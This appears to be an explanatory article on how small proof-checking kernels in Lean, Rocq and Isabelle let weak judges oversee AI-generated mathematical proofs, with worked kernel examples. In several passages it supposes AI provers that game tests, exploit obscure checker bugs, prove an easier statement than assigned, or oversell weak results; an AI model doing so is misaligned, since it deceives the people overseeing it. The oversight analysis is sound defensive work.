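# Small trusted proof-checking kernels as a basis for overseeing superhuman mathematical reasoning

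## Proof assistants, kernels and the oversight problem

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language so that a machine can check them. The main examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. All three are large programs, with libraries, editors and tools that search for proofs, but only a small part of each, the kernel, checks whether a proof obeys the rules of the logic. Someone who trusts the kernel can accept a theorem without reading its proof, roughly as someone who trusts a calculator accepts the result of a long division.

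For decades people used proof assistants mostly to catch mistakes in human work. AI systems now write formal proofs too, and far more of them than anyone can read. Kernels are therefore now also used to check proofs written by systems that may be better at mathematics than the people who have to judge them.

### Proofs too long to read

Anthropic set dozens of agents running its model Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand* reported that they produced a Lean version 13 million lines long in eleven days. The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, 29,500 of which went into the final proof. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours every day, would need more than twelve years to read it all, and checking a line is much harder than reading it.

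Mathematicians already knew that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but they have no such assurance for new results. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem and formulated its results fully in Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A month later the company released 722 mathematics papers at once. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of them came with some Lean code, and that a sign error has since invalidated three of the papers without any. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), although KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt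 den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood it.

No researcher can personally verify every mathematical result, a limit that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the "trust bottleneck." Mathematicians have therefore always relied partly on referees and on what they know of the author. Neither helps much with a system that generates hundreds of papers at once and may have learned in training to produce whatever passes the test, whether or not it is correct. The Lean reference manual distinguishes "honest" proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which may contain tricks, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

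AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. This paraphrases a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) takes one approach from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a weak "verifier", either a person or a weaker model, that the output of a hard computation is correct.

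In mathematics, the oversight problem is how a weak judge, who could not have found a proof and cannot follow it, can know that the proof is right. The judge might be a referee with a week to spare, or a small model that a laboratory uses to grade a larger one. Logicians have written down exact rules for what counts as a correct proof, but nobody has done this for most of what people want from AI systems, such as advice or research plans. That makes mathematics an unusually good place to attempt oversight, and it's why the details of how a proof assistant works are worth understanding.

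### Statements, proofs and rules

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" for both a *statement*, which is a claim that could be true or false, and a *proof*, which is an argument that establishes the claim. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Its Lean proof has 13 million lines. A judge who could never read the proof may still be able to read the statement, and this is the main reason the approach is attractive.

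Reading the statement does take care, though. Buzzard gives an example of Lean code that, slightly rearranged, looks like this:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The word `Prop` marks this as a proposition, and the second line reads "for every natural number n, if n is at least 3, then for all natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ". The statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, `ℕ`, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because a statement only has to be well-formed, but Lean should never accept a proof of it.

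Code like this belongs to a *formal language*, a notation with a grammar so exact that a program can decide whether an expression is well formed and how its parts fit together. Ordinary mathematical prose is full of phrases like "clearly" and "by a similar argument", which leave gaps that a human reader fills from experience. A formal proof leaves no such gaps, because every step has to follow from earlier ones by a *rule of inference*, a fixed pattern for getting new conclusions from old. The best-known rule, modus ponens, turns a proof of "if p then q" and a proof of p into a proof of q. Applying it takes no insight, since a program only needs to confirm that the p in the first proof matches the p in the second.

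The steps of a proof start from *axioms*, statements that the system accepts without proof. A careless axiom can make false statements provable. The chapter on propositions and proofs in Lean's textbook shows how a user can declare as an axiom that the proposition `False` holds, and then derive 1 = 0 from it in one line.

Lean turns proof checking into type checking, which is easy for a computer. Every expression in Lean has a *type*, a label for what kind of thing it is. The number 3, for instance, has the type `ℕ`. Lean also treats a proposition as a type, and the things of that type are its proofs, so `t : p` means "t is a proof of p". A proof of "if p then q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q, and modus ponens is applying that function to a proof of p. To check a proof, a program works out its type and compares it with the statement being proved. Compilers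 for ordinary programming languages do a simpler version of this check when they reject code that adds a number to a piece of text.

### One theorem from keyboard to kernel

Lean's *Tactics*, another chapter of the same textbook, contains a theorem small enough to follow all the way through. A user might type the version below, which differs from the textbook's only in the order of the two assumptions and in the comments after the double dashes, which Lean ignores:

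```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (hq : q) (hp : p) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro  -- split the claim in two
  exact hp         -- settle the first half
  apply And.intro  -- split what remains
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the statement. For any two propositions p and q, if `hp` is a proof of p and `hq` is a proof of q, then "p and q and p" holds (`∧` means "and"). This is a good example because it is obviously true.

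The five lines after `by` are *tactics*, programs that each build part of a proof for the user. They are instructions for making a proof that doesn't exist yet.

Lean first *parses* the text, turning a string of characters into a tree that records how they are grouped. The parser groups `p ∧ q ∧ p` as `p ∧ (q ∧ p)`. *Macro expansion* then replaces convenient notation with plainer notation, replacing `∧` with `And`, so the claim becomes `And p (And q p)`.

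The next step is *elaboration*, which translates what the user wrote into the minimal language that the kernel checks. People leave out many details when they write mathematics, even in Lean, and the elaborator has to infer them. In this example, the user never specifies which two propositions `And.intro` should join, so the elaborator fills them in.

Running the tactics is part of elaboration as well. Lean keeps a list of *goals*, the things that still need a proof, and each tactic changes the list. The rule `And.intro` makes a proof of "a and b" out of a proof of a and a proof of b. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses that rule backwards: to prove "p and (q and p)", it's enough to prove p and to prove "q and p", so one goal turns into two. The tactic `exact hp` then closes the goal p by handing over the proof `hp`. Behind the scenes each step fills in a bit more of an expression, with a question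 mark here for each missing piece:

| Tactic | Goals left | Expression so far |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `p ∧ q ∧ p` | `?` |
| `apply And.intro` | `p` and `q ∧ p` | `And.intro ? ?` |
| `exact hp` | `q ∧ p` | `And.intro hp ?` |
| `apply And.intro` | `q` and `p` | `And.intro hp (And.intro ? ?)` |
| `exact hq` | `p` | `And.intro hp (And.intro hq ?)` |
| `exact hp` | none | `And.intro hp (And.intro hq hp)` |

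The expression in the last row is the main part of the *proof term*, the complete low-level proof object. The full term also has an opening part that introduces p, q, `hp` and `hq`. The textbook gives a second, two-line script for the same theorem that produces exactly the same term. A user could also skip tactics and type the term by hand. Once the term is ready, it makes no difference who or what wrote the script, or how clever they had to be.

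The kernel then takes the statement and the term, and works out the term's type from the inside out. `hq` is a proof of q and `hp` is a proof of p, so `And.intro hq hp` is a proof of "q and p". The outer `And.intro` combines `hp` with that proof to give a proof of "p and (q and p)". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. Lean then stores the theorem, and later proofs can use it.

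If a bug in a tactic had put `hq` where the first `hp` belongs, the term would prove "q and (q and p)", which doesn't match the theorem's statement, and the kernel would reject it. This is why the Lean manual's chapter on tactics describes the worst outcome of a buggy tactic as a confusing error message rather than an incorrect proof. The same applies to a tactic script from a large AI model, because the kernel checks only the resulting term, however the script produced it.

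In practice the stages overlap a little. Lean processes a file one command at a time and finishes each command before parsing the next, according to the Lean manual's chapter on elaboration. The last stage is a compiler, which turns Lean code into runnable programs, but compilation is separate from checking whether a proof is valid.

### Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and Mathlib

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine a small, trustworthy kernel with strong automation, according to the history in the Lean manual. Lean has since become the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and nearly all of the large AI proofs of 2026 mentioned above are written in it.

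In Rocq, too, tactics build a proof term and a kernel checks its type. The Rocq manual connects this separation with the *de Bruijn criterion*, which requires that a small program be able to check a system's proofs independently.

Isabelle differs somewhat in that its kernel normally carries out each inference as the proof proceeds, rather than checking a finished proof term. Isabelle too has a serious body of formalised mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) notes that Manuel Eberl and collaborators formalised a substantial part of the theory of the Riemann zeta function in it.

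A proof assistant has very little mathematics built in, so somebody has to supply the definitions of things like prime numbers and integrals. For Lean, the main source is *Mathlib*, a library that people write and review together. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts it at over two million lines of carefully curated code, covering most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school. The AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is several times as long. Mathlib matters to a weak judge because, if a theorem's statement uses only Mathlib definitions, human experts have already reviewed the terms of the claim, whereas perhaps nobody has reviewed definitions that an AI system supplied itself.

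### What an accepted proof rests on

In the small example the kernel's answer was obviously right. With 13 million lines nobody can see that it's right, and the judge has to ask what the answer depends on. The usual name for everything that must be correct, if "accepted" is to mean that the theorem holds, is the *trusted base*. It's larger than the kernel:

- the axioms, together with the logic they belong to;
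- the code around the kernel, which reads the user's text and passes the proof along;
- the statement, which has to express the theorem that people had in mind;
- the kernel itself, a program that can have bugs like any other;
- the machine that runs it.

The last item matters in practice. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof on his own computer, it ran out of memory. He finished the job on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that was lent to him by Anthropic, whose proof he was checking.

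## Why a judge can accept a proof it cannot follow

Almost thirty years before Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof, Pollack (1997) imagined nearly the same situation in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*. Someone hands over a few computer files and says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is far too long to read. What reason do the files give anyone to believe the theorem?

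Pollack's answer is to stop trying to believe the proof directly, and to believe in a small program that checks it. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A program can check each step of a formal proof mechanically, by comparing the step with a fixed list of rules.
2. If every step follows the rules, the theorem is true as long as the axioms are.
3. The checking program is small enough for people to audit.
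4. Therefore, a judge who trusts the program can be confident of any theorem it accepts, without trusting the prover or grasping the ideas in the proof.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, since a notation whose rules no program could apply wouldn't count as formal. Premise 2 describes the main difference between formal proofs and ordinary reasoning. If an informal argument has 300 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 5%. But a rule like modus ponens can never lead from true statements to a false one, so thirty million such steps are as safe as three. The remaining doubt concerns the rules and the checker, and it's mostly the same for long and short proofs.

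Most worries about machine-checked proofs challenge one of these premises. The suspicion that the axioms are false or contradict each other challenges premise 2. Premise 3 is open to doubt because auditors can miss bugs even in a small kernel, and because the judge also relies on code around the kernel that nobody audited. Even if all three premises hold, the theorem may be misstated, so that the formal version is true but isn't the one people had in mind. Finally, someone who objects that nobody understands the proof can accept the whole argument and still question how much it is worth to know only that a theorem is true.

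### Three years of Sundays

The argument would be of little use if checking a proof were as hard as finding it. A famous calculation shows how much easier checking can be. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, or 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is composite, meaning it's the product of smaller whole numbers, but his method didn't reveal them.

Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) describes how he found the factors. He first worked out what form a factor would have to take and sifted the numbers up to sixteen million, without success. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2⁶⁷ − 1, because x² − y² always splits into (x − y)(x + y). He studied the remainders x would have to leave when divided by various small numbers, which narrowed the candidates to a sequence spaced 1,323,536,760 apart. Further sifting led him to x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783. Subtracting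 and adding these gives the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Cole told the mathematician Eric Temple Bell in 1911 that this had taken "Three years of Sundays," according to the Mathematical Association of America.

Checking the answer takes one multiplication. *Lecture sans paroles* (ThatsMaths, 2016) retells Bell's account, in which Cole presented the result to the American Mathematical Society without saying a word. He worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on one side of the blackboard, multiplied the two factors on the other side, got the same number and sat down to applause. The audience could check the result without knowing how he had found the factors or trusting him.

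Software now finds these factors almost instantly, so the gap has nearly closed for this number. But the multiplication proves the same thing whether the factors came from years of work, a computer or a lucky guess.

For proofs in general the gap is even wider. Barendregt and Wiedijk point out in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that provability is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. But it is decidable whether a given formal text proves a given statement, so a program can always check this.

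### From one number to all numbers

Cole's multiplication settles a question about a single number, but even some questions of that kind can't be checked so easily. The number 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, so it has no factors to multiply, and showing that it's prime takes an argument that none exist. The mathematician Seelhoff had published such an argument, but Cole called it "hardly satisfactory" and did his own computation to make sure.

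Most theorems are about infinitely many cases. Asterisk's *Automating Math* points out that a calculator can verify that 2 + 2 = 4 but can't verify the proof that the square root of two is irrational. The theorem rules out every fraction, and no calculation can try them all.

Induction is one way for a finite proof to cover infinitely many cases. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, gives the example of a formula for adding up squares:

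0² + 1² + 2² + … + n² = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6

A computer could test this for the first billion values of n and still leave infinitely many untested. The proof needs only two parts. When n is 0, both sides are 0. Now suppose the formula holds for some n. Adding the next square, (n + 1)², to both sides turns the right-hand side into

n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 + (n + 1)² = (n + 1)(n + 2)(2n + 3)/6

which is the original formula with n + 1 in place of n. So the formula holds for 0, therefore for 1, therefore for 2, and so on forever. A checker has to confirm a few lines of algebra and one use of the induction rule, and the result holds for every n. A formal proof therefore does for general statements what Cole's factors did for 2⁶⁷ − 1. It may take years to find, but checking it is mechanical.

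### Automath and the de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began designing a system for checking mathematics by computer around 1966. In *Automath*, de Bruijn (1968) presented a language for writing mathematics whose rules involve "little more than the art of substitution". Each line of an Automath text introduces a name and gives its category, which Lean calls a type. A name with the category TRUE(P) and a proper definition stands for a proof of P, much as `t : p` does in Lean. In *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022) call Automath the first theorem prover that actually worked, and write that it inspired the calculus of constructions, the logic that Rocq grew from.

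Henk Barendregt named the *de Bruijn criterion* in a 1997 article, quoted in pqnelson's *On Kernel Size*. Because a complicated system may have software errors, he proposed that "proof-objects should be public", in a formalism such that "a reasonably simple proof-checker can verify them", and that people should be able to verify the checker's own program "by hand". Barendregt and Wiedijk later defined the criterion as "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". This definition places more emphasis on independence, which lets anyone who doubts the verdict run a different checker that they trust.

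Both versions require a proof to check. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, de Bruijn disapproved of "black box systems", which report that they have filled a gap in an argument but have already discarded the proof. By the same standard, a company that announced a theorem but kept the formal proof private would be asking for the old kind of trust, however carefully it had checked the proof in-house.

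Premise 3, that the checker is small, isn't guaranteed either. Pollack reports J Moore's remark that NQTHM, an early automatic prover, was for years longer than all the proofs it had checked combined. Anyone who wanted to believe those results would have done better to read the proofs than the program. This changed only when Natarajan Shankar used NQTHM to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

### Pollack's two questions

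Pollack divides the problem of believing a machine-checked theorem into two questions: whether the file is a derivation in the formal system, and whether the formula it derives means what people say it means. A machine can answer the first question but not the second, because the second requires comparing a formal statement with an idea in somebody's head.

The argument from premises 1 to 3 concerns only whether the formal statement has been derived. To establish what the statement means, a person has to read it, any assumptions the proof leaves outstanding, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. They can skip the lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof, because the checker has already checked them. In the Fermat proof, this includes nearly all of the intermediate theorems.

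Pollack thinks that working out what a formal theorem means is no harder than doing so for a conventional one. He may be right, but that helps a weak judge less in fields where even the conventional statement is hard to understand. Anyone who remembers school algebra can read Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas a statement about fluid flow may rest on definitions that take a course to learn. Naskrecki warns in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* that a proof can pass the checker and still prove the wrong theorem.

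The judge also has to trust the software that converts between the characters a person reads on a screen and the tree of symbols the checker works on. Pollack observes that people often overlook this when they treat a correct kernel as the only critical part.

### Proof-carrying code

Computer security researchers have applied the same argument to programs from suppliers they had good reason to distrust. In *proof-carrying code*, anyone who wants to run a program on someone else's machine must attach a formal proof that the program is safe, and the machine's owner checks the proof before running the program.

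In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to make the trusted part of such a system as small as possible. They wanted to prove that a program running on a Sparc processor never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. Their whole trusted base was fewer than 2,700 lines of code. The Java virtual machines of the time, which also had to protect a computer from untrusted programs, had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines. Researchers had found about one security-relevant bug for every 3,000 lines in early Java browsers.

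The specification of the safety theorem took up 1,865 of those 2,700 lines, largely because it had to describe how the processor behaves. The recipient has to trust the specification as well as the checker, since even a perfect checker doesn't help if the specification states the wrong theorem.

In Appel and colleagues' setup, the adversary provides only the proof. The recipient fixes the axioms, because a supplier who could add one could prove anything, and the statement, because a supplier who chose it could prove something true but irrelevant. An AI system that writes its own definitions and formal statement has considerably more freedom than this adversary. A judge who wants the same protection has to remove that freedom or read the system's definitions and statement carefully.

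### A judge that can't be persuaded

Human referees can't help being influenced by confidence, reputation and good writing, and a tired referee is likely to accept mathematics that sounds right. In a discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one participant describes a speaker's fear of "vibe proving", in which AI systems produce so much correct-sounding but incorrect mathematics that they overwhelm the usual ways of vetting it.

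A kernel only checks the proof term against the statement, so an AI system can't change the result by adding an eloquent or dishonest explanation. Unless it exploits a bug, the system can get a theorem accepted only by supplying a proof of it.

De Bruijn doubted that a checking system could establish its own reliability. He argued that if someone tells us a story and then insists, in the same convincing tone, that it's true, our doubts "should not be allowed to melt away". He thought it better to get support from a different person. Likewise, an AI prover's own claim that a proof is correct should count for very little compared with the result from a separate checking program.

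Some other proposals for overseeing AI depend on persuasion. In *debate*, two AI models argue in front of a weak judge, who decides which is right. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that this assumes two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. A kernel needs only one prover, which can be dishonest, because a proof that passes the kernel's check is valid regardless of who wrote it.

Kernels apply to far fewer claims than debate, though, since debate is also meant to work for claims that depend on human judgement. Even in mathematics, a persuasive system can mislead the person who interprets the theorem by describing a weak formal result so that it sounds strong.

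### Whether trust has only moved to a program

One objection is that the judge has merely replaced trust in a mathematician with trust in software. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an influential version of this objection in 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem gradually, as other people read, use and test it, whereas a machine-checked proof has to be believed "blindly as a pure act of faith" or not at all.

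Pollack agrees that belief in mathematics is partly social, but thinks people can apply the same social process to checkers. They can read the code, run it on other machines, or write a second checker and compare the verdicts. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, adds that somebody who "absolutely distrusts the supplied proof" can write the checker.

Using a proof checker shifts trust from referees to the checker. This is an improvement because a referee has to start again with each paper, while one careful audit of the checker counts towards every proof it will ever accept. People can also finish the audit before the prover has written anything.

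The checker itself needs checking. Barendregt argues that the chain of tools has to end in one simple enough to need no further tool, which is possible because the rules of a suitable logic fit in a couple of pages. Adding rules can introduce errors, and he gives the example of the software for driverless metro trains in Paris, which needed proofs of about 25,000 propositions. Engineers added derivation rules to make their prover more powerful, and when they took no special care, 2% to 5% of the added rules were flawed and led to incorrect statements.

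Pollack concedes part of the objection. A person can understand a small checker, but not the compiler, operating system and processor underneath it. Verifying those would produce another enormous formal proof, which would need a trusted checker too. Belief in a machine-checked theorem therefore depends a little on physics, in a way that he thinks belief in an ordinary proof doesn't. De Bruijn also saw no way to get an absolute guarantee, although he considered computers better than people "in every respect" at mechanical checking.

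In practice Pollack worried less about the machine than about bugs in the checker, because different computers are very unlikely to make the same mistake. This is reasonable for accidental errors. But a capable and dishonest prover might search for an obscure bug that no honest user would hit, so the judge can ignore the prover's motives only to the extent that the checker is correct.

### Proofs too long to check

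The other objection is that a proof might be too long even for a computer, and in principle some are. Barendregt explains why, for any limit on proof length that a program can calculate from the length of the theorem, some theorem's shortest proof must exceed it. Otherwise a program could decide whether any statement is provable by trying every text up to the limit, and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this.

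This matters less than it seems to, because the prover faces the same barrier, and a judge only has to check proofs that a person or machine has managed to produce. The judge needs the work of checking to grow roughly in line with the length of the proof. In the 1970s, de Bruijn's group tested whether it does. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath, and de Bruijn reports that the growth stayed linear throughout. Memory was a problem on the computers of the time, but speed never was.

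A short proof can still require a very long computation. Pollack's example uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could ever compute its value at 100. Suppose a proof has to show that ack(100) − ack(100) = 0. If checking the proof requires computing ack(100), the checker will never finish. If the proof instead shows that n − n = 0 for every n and applies this to ack(100), the check is trivial. It's fair to leave this problem to the supplier, who can choose the easier proof or, as Pollack suggests, attach notes that save the checker from searching. The judge can set a time limit and reject any proof that exceeds it, which may mean rejecting a true theorem but never means accepting a false one.

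People disagree about how much of a proof it's practical to write down. In *What is a formal proof?* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016), Andrej Bauer argues that complete derivations are too big to store or send, and that proof assistants save something closer to instructions for rebuilding them. In the comments, Günter Rote responds by citing the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. A version of that proof in elementary steps took up roughly 100 megabytes when compressed, which is small enough to send.

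The AI proofs of 2026 are harder to check, as Buzzard found when his own computer could not handle the Fermat proof. A judge without access to a bigger machine has to trust other people again, though only to run the checker and report the result.

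## How a kernel checks a proof in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

How long a check takes and how much code the judge has to trust depend on the kernel's design. Two designs are common. Lean and Rocq have kernels that check finished proof terms, while the kernels of Isabelle and the related system HOL Light carry out each inference as the proof runs and normally keep only the resulting theorem.

### Propositions as types

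Lean and Rocq use essentially the same logic, the *calculus of inductive constructions*, according to *50 years of proof assistants*, a history by Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson. Both treat propositions as types, as the earlier Lean examples showed. Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, lists the type that corresponds to each of the main logical symbols. In plain words:

| Proposition | What a proof of it consists of |
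|---|---|
| `p → q` (if p then q) | a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q |
| `p ∧ q` (p and q) | a proof of p paired with a proof of q |
| `p ∨ q` (p or q) | a proof of one of them, with a label for which |
| `∀ x : A, P x` (P holds for every x) | a function that takes any x of type A and returns a proof of P for that x |
| `∃ x : A, P x` (P holds for some x) | a particular x paired with a proof of P for that x |

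A proof of a statement about "every x" is a function whose output type depends on its input. If `h` is a proof of Barendregt's formula for adding up squares, then `h 3` is a proof of the formula for n = 3 and `h 100` is a proof of it for n = 100. The formulas for n = 3 and n = 100 are different propositions, so `h 3` and `h 100` have different types. The notation `(x : A) → B` stands for the type of functions that take an x of type A and return something of type B, where B may mention x. "If p then q" is the simple case in which B doesn't mention x.

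### Application and conversion

Two rules do much of the work when a kernel checks a proof term. The *application rule* is for using a function:

> If f : (x : A) → B and a : A, then f a : B[a/x].

Here `f a` means f applied to a, and B[a/x] means B with a in place of x. When B doesn't contain x, this is modus ponens.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, Chris Bailey's guide to writing a checker, gives the rule in a few lines of pseudocode. The program works out the type of f and stops with an error if it isn't a function type. It then works out the type of a and stops with an error if this differs from A. Otherwise it replaces x with a in B and returns the result.

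The *conversion rule* settles when two types count as the same:

> If e : A, and A is definitionally equal to B, then e : B.

Two expressions are *definitionally equal* if they become the same after the kernel unfolds definitions and carries out computations. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) gives the rule in almost this form. The rule lets a proof leave computations to the kernel, and a large part of the kernel's code exists to support it.

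### Checking a small proof

Modus ponens can itself be a theorem, with a proof short enough to type by hand:

```
theorem mp : ∀ p q : Prop, p → (p → q) → q :=
  fun p q hp hpq => hpq hp
```

In Lean, `fun x => e` is the function that takes x and returns e. This proof is a function with four inputs: the propositions p and q, a proof `hp` of p, and a proof `hpq` of "if p then q". The elaborator fills in the type of each input, so the kernel receives this term:

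```
fun (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q) => hpq hp
```

The kernel then proceeds as follows:

1. It confirms that the statement is a type, and that every variable in it belongs to some "for all" or function.
2. It opens up the function one input at a time. For each input it checks that the label after the colon is a type, and from then on treats the input as a fixed but unknown thing of that type. It now has p : Prop, q : Prop, hp : p and hpq : p → q.
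3. It reaches `hpq hp`, which is an application. The type of `hpq` is p → q, a function type whose input has to be a proof of p.
4. The type of `hp` is p, as required.
5. By the application rule, `hpq hp` has type q.
6. It closes the function again by putting the inputs back in reverse order. This gives (p → q) → q, then p → (p → q) → q, and finally ∀ p q : Prop, p → (p → q) → q.
7. It compares this type with the theorem's statement. They match, so it accepts the proof.

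A wrong proof can fail at several of these steps. If the term ended in `hp hpq` instead, the kernel would stop at step 3, because `hp` is a proof of p and not a function. If it ended in `hpq hpq`, the kernel would stop at step 4, because the function needs a proof of p and the argument is a proof of "if p then q". The Lean manual gives an example of this second kind of mistake, `Nat.succ "two"`, which tries to compute the number after a piece of text. The error message says that the argument has type `String` where Lean expected `Nat`.

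If the term ends in just `hp`, every step still follows the rules, and the kernel infers the type ∀ p q : Prop, p → (p → q) → p. The term is therefore a valid proof of a different theorem, and the kernel rejects it only at step 7. An AI prover that proved something easier than the assigned theorem would also fail at this step, as long as someone else had set the statement.

A user would normally see these errors earlier, because the elaborator also checks types, but the kernel doesn't rely on that check.

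### Proof by computation

Lean accepts `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", as a complete proof of 2 + 2 = 4. `rfl` proves that a thing equals itself, in this case that 4 = 4. It also proves 2 + 2 = 4 by the conversion rule, if the kernel can establish by computation that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same.

Lean builds the natural numbers from `zero` and a function `succ`, which gives the next number, so 2 is `succ (succ zero)`. Two equations define addition: n + zero is n, and n + succ m is succ (n + m). The kernel uses them from left to right:

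```
2 + 2  =  2 + succ (succ zero)
       →  succ (2 + succ zero)
       →  succ (succ (2 + zero))
       →  succ (succ 2)
```

The last line is the number two places after 2, which is 4.

This method is impractical for large numbers. Writing out Cole's number, 2⁶⁷ − 1, would take about 148 quintillion copies of `succ`. Lean's kernel can therefore pass additions, multiplications and powers of specific numbers to ordinary arithmetic software and use the answers. A kernel with these shortcuts can confirm Cole's factorisation at once, but the judge then has to trust the arithmetic software as well. A checker also has to confirm that the file it receives defines these operations in the way the shortcuts assume. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists this as an open issue for independent checkers, because nobody has settled on a way to do it.

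Computation also has limits when an expression contains a variable. The kernel can simplify n + zero to n, using the first equation for addition. It can't simplify zero + n, because neither equation applies unless n is written as zero or as a successor. Proving that zero + n equals n for every n takes induction. This is a nuisance when types depend on numbers. Lean's *The Type System* defines a type `LengthList String n`, whose members are sequences of exactly n pieces of text. A sequence of length n + 1 doesn't automatically count as one of length 1 + n, even though the two numbers are equal. Paulson gives this limitation as one of the difficulties with such types.

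### Universes

Every expression in Lean has a type, including types themselves. The type of 3 is `ℕ`, and the type of `ℕ` is `Type`. `Type` cannot have the type `Type`, because a type of all types that contains itself leads to a contradiction, much as the set of all sets does in naive set theory. Lean instead has an infinite sequence of *universes*. `Prop` is at the bottom, and its type is `Type`, whose type is `Type 1`, whose type is `Type 2`, and so on.

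The kernel has to work out where each type belongs on the ladder. A function type usually goes at least as high as the types it mentions. Propositions are an exception, since "for every x, P" is always in `Prop`, however large the collection that x ranges over. The theorem `mp` above depends on this, because its statement quantifies over all propositions and is still a proposition itself.

Universe levels can contain variables, so that one definition of a list works at every level. To check whether one level is at most another, the kernel sometimes has to consider two cases, one where a variable is zero and one where it is the successor of another level. The pseudocode for this comparison in *Type Checking in Lean 4* is about two dozen lines long, and an auditor could check it carefully in an afternoon.

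### Inductive types

The natural numbers are an *inductive type*, a type defined by listing the ways to make its members. These ways are called *constructors*, and for the natural numbers they are `zero` and `succ`. According to the Lean manual, every concrete type in Lean is inductive except universes and function types. Many logical notions are therefore inductive types. "And" has a single constructor, the `And.intro` of the earlier example, and `False` has no constructors, so nobody can prove it.

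For each inductive type, the kernel generates a *recursor*, a general method for getting a result for every member of the type. The recursor for natural numbers, given in Carneiro (2025), takes a result for zero and a way to get from the result for n to the result for succ n, and produces a result for every n. This is induction when the results are proofs and recursive computation when they are numbers. The equations for addition come from the recursive computation.

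The kernel can't accept every list of constructors, because some produce contradictions. Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, which sets out Lean's type theory in full, gives the example of a type `bad` whose one constructor makes a member of `bad` out of any function from `bad` to yes or no. Each such function picks out a subset of `bad`, the members it maps to yes, so the constructor would give every subset its own member of `bad`. This is impossible, because Cantor proved that a collection always has more subsets than members. The kernel blocks such definitions with a *positivity* check, which forbids the new type from appearing to the left of an arrow in a constructor's input.

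Checking gets more complicated when a definition uses another inductive type. A tree might consist of a node with a list of smaller trees, so the definition of `Tree` mentions `List Tree`. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, worked out from the source code how Lean 4 handles this. The kernel makes a copy of `List` that can hold only trees, checks the copy and `Tree` together, and generates the recursors. It then replaces the copy with the real `List` everywhere, so the copy never appears outside the kernel. Lean 3 did this translation outside the kernel, according to the Zulip Chat Archive. In July 2026 the Lean developers fixed a soundness bug in the Lean 4 kernel's treatment of these nested types, according to that year's release notes.

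### Which parts are hard to audit

The rules for applying and unfolding functions are short, and an error in them would probably show up quickly. Inductive types are much harder to get right, because the kernel has to check several conditions on each definition and then generate new rules from it.

The test for definitional equality is also intricate, mostly for the sake of speed. The kernel tries to unfold as few definitions as possible, because unfolding all of them on both sides and doing every computation could take far too long in real mathematics. If one side uses a definition that rests on twelve layers of earlier definitions and the other uses one that rests on ten, the kernel unfolds the twelve-layer one first, because this is more likely to make the two sides match. It also stores comparisons that have already failed.

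*Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that large libraries come to depend on the order in which Lean's kernel tries steps. This order doesn't change which theorems are true, but a checker with a simpler strategy may be too slow to check Mathlib. Anyone auditing a practical checker therefore has to read its optimisations as well as the rules of the logic.
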